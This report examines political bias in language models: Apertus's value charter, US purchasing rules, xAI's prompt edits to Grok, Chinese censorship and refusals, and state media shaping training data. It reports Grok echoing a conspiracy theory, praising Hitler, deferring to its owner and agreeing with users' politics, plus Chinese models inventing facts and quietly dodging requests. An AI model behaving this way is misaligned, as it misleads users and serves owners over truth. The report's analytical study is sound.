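| Pythia | 12 billion | The same statements | Too many invalid answers, and no assistant version to test |
| Apertus | 8 and 70 billion | None in its makers' technical reports | None |

Only the OLMo 2 result is a fair comparison, and it suggests that having a nonprofit developer made little difference. But it covers one nonprofit's models from 2024, and doesn't rule out a difference in larger models or in other kinds of request.

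Shared training text could explain the similarity. Ceron and colleagues found that most of the political documents in the training data of both OLMo 3 and Pythia lean left. They also report that OLMo 3 and Apertus 8B share two large datasets, which is some reason to expect Apertus to lean left as well.

There are also reasons to expect a difference. About 40% of Apertus's pretraining text is in languages other than English, and models often look less left-leaning outside English. Its makers also removed pages from websites that had asked AI companies not to collect them, including pages collected before the request. If left-leaning and right-leaning publishers make such requests at different rates, that would change the political mix of the data.

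Barmettler's analysis of the Smartvote questionnaire covered 66 models from the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel. It did not include the Swiss model Apertus, which would be an obvious candidate for a Swiss political test.

### How a public model got its values

Apertus shows that a public developer can do things differently by publishing the values it trains for. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes a charter of 11 articles based on Swiss traditions such as neutrality, federalism and consensus. Under the charter, the model should avoid "taking sides too soon", separate facts from advocacy, and distinguish defending fundamental rights from "taking contested partisan positions".

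The charter has some political content. One clause favours "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts", and a voter who wants an immediate end to fossil fuels or immigration could reasonably object to it. Another clause favours local and decentralised solutions.

To check public support, the team surveyed 163 Swiss residents, about 88% of whom passed an attention check. Each read all 11 articles and rated how far chatbots should follow them. Agreement averaged 97.3%, excluding neutral answers. But few people oppose accuracy or courtesy in general. A Social Democrat and a supporter of the right-wing Swiss People's Party could both endorse the charter and still disagree about whether a given answer on asylum is fair.

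Turning the charter into behaviour took several steps:

1. The team separated controversial prompts from ordinary ones and collected several possible answers to each.
2. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, read the charter and rated each answer to a controversial prompt from 1 to 9. It then compared the top five answers in pairs.
3. The training program turned these results into a rank among ten reference answers that Apertus itself had written. An answer that did at least as well as eight of the ten would get 0.8.
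4. The program adjusted Apertus's weights to make high-ranking answers more likely.

A public institution wrote the principles, but a commercial model, Qwen, judged which answers satisfied them. For ordinary topics, the team used a scoring model built on Meta's Llama 3.1. If either model has a political lean, some of it could pass to Apertus. The team tested the Qwen judge on answers that Qwen itself had made worse step by step. This test measures whether the judge can recognise a bad answer, but not whether it treats left and right alike.

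In *Apertus 1.5*, the paper on the newer version, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) count "open values" as part of full openness, alongside open weights, data, code and training recipes. They gave their 8-billion-parameter model a dedicated stage of charter training but released the 70-billion-parameter model without it. They also published copies of the smaller model from before and after that stage, so anyone could give both copies the same political questions and measure what the charter training changed. Outsiders can't do this with Claude or GPT.

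Public ownership hasn't protected Apertus from other biases. When reporters for Swissinfo's *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* asked it to invent a single engineer who plays video games, it described a 30-year-old man from Zurich. For a cleaner with three children, it described a Puerto Rican woman named Maria Rodriguez. The reporters found similar patterns in ChatGPT, though their few prompts tested for stereotypes rather than political lean. An AI executive they interviewed still considers public models more responsible than those of profit-driven companies. The ethicist Ning Wang is more cautious in SATW's *Ethics cannot be an afterthought*, arguing that transparency can expose a model's value choices but can't settle them.

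Any future comparison must also account for a gap in ability. In Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026), an engineer at a firm that uses Apertus estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it launched in September 2025. That gap alone could move Apertus's scores toward the centre.

### What the US government asks of its suppliers

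On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it should be nonpartisan and not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

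Read literally, the word "intentionally" exempts any lean that comes from web text or from examples that nobody chose for their politics. The order also lets vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt or test results, and it discourages agencies from demanding the model's weights.

Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, issued the detailed rules in December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeats the two conditions but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies must request at least four things from a vendor:

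- a policy on acceptable use;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the rules.

An agency that wants more information can ask about post-training, system prompts, content filters and changes made to satisfy foreign governments. It can also ask for the results of bias tests. The guidance gives paired political prompts as an example of such a test but doesn't set a passing score.

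Suppose an agency buys a chatbot and an employee reports that it writes better arguments for one party. The agency can demand a correction. If the vendor refuses, the agency can end the contract and, under the executive order, charge the vendor for removing the system. The outcome depends heavily on what officials accept as evidence of bias.

Free open-source models are exempt from the contract requirements, although agencies should still check them before use. An agency could therefore download OLMo or Apertus without getting the required documents from the developer. It is less clear whether Llama is exempt, because Meta's licence restricts some uses.

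The rules are now in effect. Digital Policy Alert records that the deadline for agencies to update their purchasing policies passed on March 11, 2026. In May, the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) made the requirements mandatory department-wide, including in all new solicitations and orders for language models. Agencies need to add the terms to older contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend. The budget office's guidance expires in December 2027 unless its director extends it.

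### How the companies responded

Meta raised the problem before the order was issued, in its April 2025 announcement of Llama 4. It wrote that leading models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and blamed the training data available on the internet. It reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on such topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, and gave strongly slanted answers half as often as Llama 3.3, which put it level with Grok.

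These were Meta's own measurements, and a competitor's test was less favourable. In Anthropic's comparison that November, Llama 4 refused 9% of requests and came last. Both results could be accurate, since Meta compared Llama 4 mainly with its predecessor and Anthropic used different prompts. Meta was also changing its approach to politics more broadly. Brookings recounts that Mark Zuckerberg had apologised earlier in 2025 for "too much censorship" on the company's social networks.

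Anthropic published its test while the administration was criticising the company. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology, and that complaints of bias had become a business risk for the whole industry. Anthropic's system prompt told Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and to describe each side's views well enough that its supporters would recognise them. But the company had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, well before the order, so the order can't have started this work, though political pressure may have affected when and how Anthropic publicised it.

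Brookings tested whether the political leanings of the models themselves had changed. Its researchers reused the wording of Rozado's 2024 study, asked each question three times in fresh chats and compared the most common answers with Rozado's results. Among the mainstream chatbots, only Grok had clearly shifted right on the Political Compass, and it still came out as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz. The others remained left of centre when they answered.

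That last condition matters because Gemini consistently refused to answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than Claude Sonnet 4. A company worried about accusations of bias might well train its model to decline political questions instead of giving conservative answers, and a quiz score would not reflect that change. Brookings ran its tests in 2025, so the results don't cover what happened after agencies began adding the new terms to their contracts.

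Later evidence doesn't show a general move to the right either. Barmettler compared 12 pairs of older and newer models on the Swiss questionnaire, and six moved in each direction. The comparison is too small to rule out a trend, because even if three-quarters of all models were moving the same way, a test of this size would detect it only about 39% of the time. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan analysed open-ended answers from eight models in 2026 and found that all eight still favoured libertarian-left arguments overall. Grok 4 came closest to balance on economics, opening with the left-wing side in 52.3% of its answers, compared with 55% to 61% for the others.

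### A remedy for bias or pressure on speech?

Supporters of the order see it as a buyer refusing a defective product. Its examples include an AI model that changed the race of popes and Vikings in pictures, and another that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other races. *New Trump EO Bans Govt Purchases of AI Systems That Promote DEI*, an article on the conservative site Legal Insurrection, rejects the charge of censorship and argues that the aim is to base government systems on facts instead of "ideological narratives". The order leaves companies free to sell other models to the public. Its reliance on disclosure resembles what Fisher and colleagues recommend for developers who can't achieve full neutrality.

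Critics answer that the order is not neutral about what counts as bias. It lists "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts that distort AI, and names no ideology associated with the right. Brookings is alarmed by pressure on companies to make their chatbots more conservative, and warns that it would undermine trust. The pressure could also affect people who never use a government system, because changing one model for everybody may be cheaper than maintaining a separate federal version. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the guidance bans no particular model. The firm still calls it the federal government's most significant regulation of AI so far, because federal purchasing can shape how companies build their products.

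An article in Lawfare makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the guidance is too weak, because vendors can evaluate themselves and existing contracts are largely unaffected. On this view, the rules may produce more paperwork about bias without reducing the bias itself.

The results so far fit that criticism better than either the supporters' hopes or the fear of a forced shift to the right. GPT-5.5 gave the Washington Post mostly left-leaning answers three months after the agencies' deadline. But those answers came from the public version, and one configured for a federal agency could behave differently.

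## Can an owner or a state push a model's answers?

US purchasing rules have so far had little visible effect on the politics of chatbots, but owners and governments can also act more directly. Elon Musk's company can rewrite Grok's system prompt overnight, and the Chinese government can stop a chatbot from launching. Because Grok is a closed product, a change to it reaches every user at once. Many Chinese models have public weights, so any restriction trained into them is in every downloaded copy.

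### How xAI changed Grok in 2025

Musk describes Grok as committed to "political neutrality" and "maximally truth-seeking", according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. But after its launch in 2023, he and many of his fans often found its answers too "woke". xAI, the company that then ran Grok, could respond with little effort by editing the system prompt.

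Some edits had nothing to do with left and right. In February 2025, a change to Grok 3's prompt shielded Musk from claims that he spread misinformation. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and said that reviewers had missed the change. In May, another employee, apparently acting alone, added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa, which is a conspiracy theory. Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI disabled the passage.

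Other changes followed Musk's complaints about particular answers. In June, Grok told an X user that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns (WBUR, 2025). *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) reports that he also asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, by which he meant claims that were politically incorrect but true. The request shows that he wanted to influence the training data as well as the prompt, but it doesn't show that xAI trained on the replies.

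By July 6, Grok's system prompt included an instruction to give "politically incorrect" answers. It also included one to assume that media viewpoints were biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction. Grok's account called the posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration", according to PolitiFact, which asked xAI for comment and got no reply. Grok's statement is weak evidence about the cause, because a chatbot cannot reliably report how its developer changed it.

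On July 8, Grok answered that there were "potentially infinite" genders. On July 11, it received new instructions not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". It then called the idea of infinite genders "subjective fluff" and answered that there were scientifically only two. On July 15, xAI brought back an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers.

That day xAI also explained why its new model, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. xAI said that when a user asked what the model "thought" about a controversial subject, it inferred that it should agree with xAI or Musk and searched for his posts on X. The company changed the system prompt in response, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). If xAI's explanation is right, a model can follow its owner's politics without being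 told to.

### Testing Grok before and after a change

According to The Decoder, The New York Times tested how xAI's edits to Grok's system prompt changed its answers. The newspaper used the developer interface to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and repeated them with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. With the July 11 prompt, Grok's answers were further right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion and discrimination.

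One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from May 16, Grok said that it could not answer "without neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, it said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* notes an exception to the conservative drift in July, just after the antisemitic posts.

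Running one model with two prompts gives stronger evidence of an owner's influence than comparing different companies' models, because only the prompt changes. Grok and ChatGPT differ in training text, post-training, size and search tools, so a gap between them could have many causes. In an invented example, ChatGPT gives conservative answers to 10 of the 41 questions and Grok gives them to 22. Musk's instructions might explain all of that gap or none of it. But if the same Grok model gives 12 conservative answers with the May prompt and 22 with the July prompt, the new prompt added ten. The tester still has to repeat each question, because a model's answers vary by chance.

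xAI also sold businesses a version of Grok without these editorial instructions. On the same questions, its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the slant of the public Grok came from deliberate editorial choices. The test supports this as far as the prompt is concerned, but it can't show who ordered each edit. Re-running an old prompt may also fail to reproduce the original answers exactly if the company has changed the weights since.

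Comparing two releases of a model is less conclusive, because the weights and the prompt may both have changed. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. In each conversation, a scripted user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked about abortion and then pressed twice for a direct answer. GPT-5.5 scored Grok's positions from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

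Grok 3 mostly agreed with whoever was asking. On a scale where 5 is neutral and higher scores are more liberal, its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 stopped agreeing with liberals, averaging between 3.9 and 4.7 for them, but still sided with conservatives, averaging 3.58 for moderate conservatives and 0.83 for strong ones. A simple average would have hidden this change. Both releases often declined to take a position, and counting each refusal as a neutral 5 gives overall averages of 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3. Timoneda notes that the shift matches Musk's public statements, but that outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended it.

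### Detecting a change that nobody announces

The New York Times could re-run old prompts because it had their text. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test that needs only a model's answers:

1. The tester asks the model the same set of general political questions on two dates, several times each.
2. A program turns every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It averages the lists for each date and calculates how similar the two averages are.
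3. The program randomly swaps answers to the same question between the two dates and recalculates the similarity. It does this many times.
4. If the real answers are more different than nearly all the shuffled ones, the model has probably changed. For example, if only 10 of 1,000 shuffles produce a similarity as low as the real one, the p-value is 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.01, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

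In a trial with Grok 4's real system prompt, the test detected all 37 changes and raised no false alarms in 13 comparisons where the prompt stayed the same. It also detected hidden instructions for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 to let a conspiracy theory influence their answers without mentioning it. But the test doesn't show whether a model has moved left or right, and a harmless change of style might also trigger it, so a person still has to read the answers.

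### Why Grok and Arya still lean left on some questions

Despite Musk's efforts, Grok 4.3 still sided with the left more often than with the right in the Washington Post's test. The Decoder suggests that xAI trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or on their outputs. A system prompt adds only a few instructions to what the model learned in training. An instruction such as "Be politically incorrect" doesn't specify a position on health insurance, so the trained weights still largely determine the answer.

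On trans rights, however, Grok took only right-leaning positions in the same test, in line with Musk's views. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone intervened on that topic. The Swedish writing tests fit this explanation, since Grok differed most from other models on migration, crime and gender. But none of these tests compared Grok before and after a known change, so the pattern could also come from its training data.

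Grok's answers also depend on who is asking. When Timoneda's scripted users revealed no opinion on climate change, Grok 4.3's answers averaged 9.64 on a scale where 10 matches the scientific consensus. When the scripted users were strong climate sceptics, the average fell to 6.78. Most political tests don't describe the user, so they may miss the answers Grok gives to conservatives.

Gab had a more explicit aim for Arya, which it says it built "with Christian values and conservative principles". It partly succeeded. Arya came out as conservative in Brookings' tests, but in the Washington Post's tests it argued for the left far more often than for the right. This may be because an instruction to be conservative is easier to apply when rating a party or answering a familiar quiz item than when the model has to produce its own arguments on an open policy question. Outsiders can't check this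 without access to Arya's training data and prompt.

### What Chinese law requires

China's rules on generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains the main duties. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that, among other things, incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and must register their algorithms before launch. Article 21 provides for penalties under other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law.

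The Cyberspace Administration of China enforces the rules and can fine companies or shut them down. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed the registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

Companies must use lawful training data and prevent their models from producing illegal content by screening it and retraining the models. During a government campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved the programs that detect and block politically sensitive content.

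### What Chinese models refuse and leave out

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating nearly every question in 100 separate conversations. The questions covered protests, dissidents, ethnic minorities and Taiwan, along with 30 less sensitive matters. The table shows how often the models refused questions asked in Chinese.

| Model | Origin | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
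| BaiChuan | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
| Five GPT and Llama 2 models | United States | 0% to 2.8% |

Refusals are only part of the censorship. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models in that part of the test. Some answers from Chinese models disputed the question, and others omitted the main point, such as one that described internet censorship as managing the internet "in accordance with the law" without mentioning the blocking of foreign websites. Others were invented. Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, but one model called him a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. An invented answer like this is harder to notice than a refusal, because a user who has never heard of Liu could believe it.

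The restrictions also affect harmless requests. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

Pan and Xu considered whether China's censored internet could explain the results without any action by the developers. If it did, the models should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology or different customers can't explain all of it. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the regulations took effect. That timing suggests the regulations played a role, but ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain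 its openness. Pan and Xu therefore do not claim that the regulations caused the refusals.

### The same request in Beijing and Washington

Comparing Chinese and American models has the same weakness as comparing Grok with ChatGPT, because the two groups differ in many ways. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by giving each model the same request with different place names. One version might mention Beijing and Shanghai, another Washington and Atlanta, and a third two invented cities. All the requests concerned lawful, nonviolent political activity. The Chinese models were DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 and Doubao. The table shows how often each group refused in English.

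| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

General caution can't explain the 62-point gap for the Chinese models, because only the place names and the word for the government changed between requests. Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but declined when the cities were Chinese and directed the user to official channels. The American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, but their gap was much smaller.

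The Chinese models were especially reluctant to help people organise. They refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise support *for* the government, but only 41.7% of requests to criticise it without organising anyone. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors similarly tolerated some criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models apply the distinction less carefully, since they still refused many requests for simple criticism. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked the models only to classify such requests, three of them correctly labelled criticism as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time.

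Counting only refusals can understate the restrictions in Chinese. In Chinese, 23% of political answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, for example by pointing to official channels, compared with about 2% in English.

### Is the restriction in the weights or in the service?

A developer can train a model to avoid a subject, or use a separate filter to block its answers. Only the trained restriction stays in a downloaded copy.

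Some Chinese restrictions clearly come from the service rather than the model. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found that Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, sometimes told the user to change the subject and then erased the whole conversation, which a model's weights can't do. Qwen's platform sometimes returned an error message about a failed data inspection. Liu and colleagues counted these blocks as refusals, so their figure of 86.1% includes some filtering by the platforms as well as the models' own refusals.

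Other evidence points to the model itself. The open-weight Qwen 2.5 72B often wrote favourably about China's political system when given a neutral request, whereas a filter can block an answer but would not normally write a favourable one. Liu and colleagues also found a gap between Chinese and foreign settings in their two open-weight models, but this evidence is weaker than it seems because the published average combines a Qwen model with Meta's Llama.

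Comparing a hosted service with a downloaded copy of the same model version would separate the effects of training from those of the system prompt and filters. If the service refused 36 of 100 questions and the copy refused 20, training would account for about 20 of the refusals, and the system prompt and filters for the other 16. Pan and Xu did not make this comparison, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the two layers.

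### Do models favour their home countries?

*Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models favour their own country's leader, as they should if developers or governments always made them patriotic. In March 2025, DeepSeek, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Grok and France's Mistral rated six world leaders on several policy areas, from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable).

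All four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy positively, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump negatively. Only DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping positively overall, though it put him slightly below neutral on human rights and rated Macron higher. DeepSeek also gave Taiwan and Japan its highest ratings among the places tested, which is hard to reconcile with a simple pro-Beijing bias. Mistral didn't favour Macron more than the other models did. Grok rated Zelenskyy very positively, contrary to Musk's stated opinion at the time.

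DeepSeek also rated Xi and China more favourably in Chinese than in English, and GPT-4o showed a similar pattern across languages. This suggests that some of the favouritism comes from the text that models learn from. But when DeepSeek rated Xi, its visible reasoning (the text it generates before its final answer) also included what looks like a rule to avoid "commentary on domestic policies". Its final answer then included the statement "We resolutely support President Xi Jinping's leadership". Such reasoning is useful evidence of a restriction, but it doesn't show whether the restriction came from training or from a hidden instruction.

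Buyl and colleagues (2026) compared the ideology of models from different parts of the world. Liu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models from different political settings take different positions, consistent with their makers' influence. Like other comparisons between developers, this one can't show what causes the differences.

### How state media reach American models

A government can also influence models it doesn't regulate, by filling the internet with its own text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this effect in six studies.

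Researchers collected about 530,000 newspaper articles based on Chinese government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi's political thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for documents that shared long passages with these articles. More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of this material by blocking those sites.

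The researchers next tested whether such text changes a model. They took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained on little Chinese text, and continued pretraining separate copies on scripted news, other state-controlled news or ordinary Chinese web pages. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original's almost 80% of the time, compared with the 50% or so expected if the training had made no difference. After 64,000 articles, its answer described China as democratic, while the answer from the copy trained on the same number of ordinary web pages still described it as autocratic. As in the earlier experiments with partisan news and Reddit posts, only the new text can explain the difference.

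Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can run this experiment on GPT or Claude, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect signs. When given the first half of distinctive phrases from state media, the companies' models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English and had the answers translated into one language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which language each answer was originally in, judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On subjects unrelated to China, they chose that answer about half the time.

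Larger models showed the same pattern under a model grader, with 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. These models are now old, but the researchers replicated the results of three of their studies with the newest models available at publication.

The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. This is a correlation, and other cultural differences could contribute. State influence may be greatest in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

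American models may also apply other countries' speech restrictions to users elsewhere. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a test in which Meta's Oversight Board sent requests for political criticism from Australia to ten commercial models. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 made all five protest flyers about Trump but none of the five about Xi. The open-weight Llama 4 Maverick also refused every flyer about Xi, and one of its responses described such criticism as potentially "sensitive or illegal" in China. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so developers can avoid this behaviour.

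### What openness changes

Publishing a model's weights doesn't protect it from its developer's politics or its government's demands. Pan and Xu warn that companies outside China that build products on Chinese models could unknowingly pass on censorship. But once someone has downloaded a model, neither the developer nor the state can secretly alter that copy, and researchers can test it again years later. Timoneda can't retest Grok 3 because xAI no longer offers it, and the comparison with Grok 4.3 was possible only because the earlier conversations had been saved.

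Finding the cause of a slant requires access to more than the weights. Waight and colleagues could count state media in CulturaX because the collection is public, but for GPT and Claude they had to infer its presence from phrases the models had memorised. Although Grok was closed, journalists could measure the effect of Musk's edits to its system prompt because they had access to past versions. Even if xAI published all of Grok's instructions, it could still change the model's politics through training examples that nobody outside the company can see.

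## What changes when anyone can alter the model?

A downloaded copy of an open-weight model answers as its developer trained it to, until somebody changes it. The comparisons of open and closed models measured those default answers and found that openness makes little consistent difference. But anyone with the weights can retrain the model to answer differently. Researchers and companies have already modified existing models to be more balanced, to be openly partisan, or to answer questions the original developer had trained them to refuse.

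### Retraining a small model to treat both sides alike

Phan and colleagues, who built the benchmark of paired subjects such as socialism and capitalism, also tried to correct the unequal treatment they had measured. They retrained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model from Alibaba, on roughly 1,000 prompts. About half were meant to train the model to use balanced wording, and the rest to train it to help fully with one-sided requests.

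The topics came from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. A language model narrowed the list to about 500 topics that divide left from right. The balance prompts were open-ended, such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". The helpfulness prompts asked how good or how bad a left-wing or right-wing policy, position or person was. For each prompt, Qwen wrote several answers and a judge scored them. Training then adjusted a small set of added weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

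Google's closed model Gemini 3.1 Pro judged Qwen's answers, with separate instructions for the two goals. For helpfulness, it rated each answer from 0, for a refusal or extreme hedging, to 5, for a direct and thoughtful reply. Qwen lost four points for a rating of 0 and gained two for a rating of 5.

Gemini had first written two answers on every topic as reference points for the balance judge, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. The judge placed Qwen's answer between them on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and the midpoint, 3, earned the most points. The judge also rated the answer's helpfulness separately.

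A model trained only to sound balanced can take the shortcut of hedging, and one trained only to be helpful can give slanted arguments for whatever the user wants. Mixing the two sets of prompts discourages both shortcuts. On the balance prompts, the researchers also multiplied the points for balance by the points for helpfulness. The table applies their point values to five kinds of answer, and the last column shows what the totals would have been if the points were added instead.

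| Answer to a balance prompt | Balance | Helpfulness | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and helpful | 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| Slightly slanted but helpful | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Strongly slanted but helpful | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Balanced but useless | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Multiplying the scores gives a useless answer zero points, instead of the four it would get if they were added. An evasive answer gets only a third of the maximum, whereas addition would score it as high as a helpful answer with a slight slant.

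The retrained model improved on the researchers' own benchmark and on tests that they had not trained it for.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment Consistency (equal wording for both sides) | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness Consistency (full help with one-sided requests) | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Anthropic's test of paired prompts | 82% | 98% |
| Position on US policy (simulated Biden −9.4, Romney +9.5) | −8.1 | −5.0 |

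After retraining, the model's first two scores were higher than those of every leading commercial model in the study. But it still leaned left when it had to choose between policies, so training it to treat the two sides alike reduced the slant in its positions without removing it.

Retraining also changed how the model valued the lives of different groups, a subject that the training didn't cover. The researchers had the model choose between outcomes for these groups and calculated how many lives in one group it traded for a life in another. Between political moderates and people of other political orientations, these rates differed from one-to-one by an average factor of about 28 before retraining and about 5 afterwards.

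Some of the gain on the main benchmark may come from familiarity, since the helpfulness prompts use one of its five phrasings, "Tell me how good X is". But Sentiment Consistency also rose from 20.2% to 60.5% on requests that began "Argue that", which the training didn't use. Anthropic's prompts differ even more from the training prompts. The experiment covers only one small model and US politics. It also tested only single questions, so it is unclear whether the balance would last through a long conversation.

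### Whose idea of balance?

Gemini defined what counted as balance in Qwen's training, because it wrote the reference answers and judged the results. If Gemini's reference answers are uneven, the midpoint between them is off-centre. Suppose that on some topic the left-wing answer is mild, at −3 on an imaginary scale from −10 to +10, and the right-wing answer is strong, at +7. The midpoint is +2, so training would push Qwen toward the right while Gemini rated it perfectly balanced.

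Phan and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They checked Gemini's reference answers and found that 97.6% of the pairs were clearly distinguishable, but two answers can be clearly distinguishable without being equally far from the centre. They haven't tried reference answers written by people.

The final scoring used a different model, GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also ranked the retrained Qwen above all the commercial models they graded, so Qwen had not just learned to produce answers that Gemini rates highly. DeepSeek was the harshest grader, giving it 45.2% for Sentiment Consistency, up from 20.6% before retraining. These graders could still miss the same problems, and no panel of left-wing and right-wing readers has rated the answers.

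People who retrain an open-weight model can pass on a closed company's standards to it, much as Apertus may have picked up some standards from the Qwen model that judged its answers. But because the weights are available, another group could repeat the training with a different judge, or with reference answers written by party members, and compare the results.

### Removing censorship from DeepSeek's R1

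Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons. The company named the result R1 1776, after the year of American independence. According to *R1dacted* (2025), Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and built a training set of 40,000 prompts about them in several languages.

In its model card for *R1 1776*, Perplexity describes the answers as "unbiased, accurate, and factual". The company tested the model on more than 1,000 sensitive examples, using people and model graders. It also found that the model's mathematics and reasoning were as good as the original's. Perplexity has an interest in such results, but outsiders could download the weights and check its claims.

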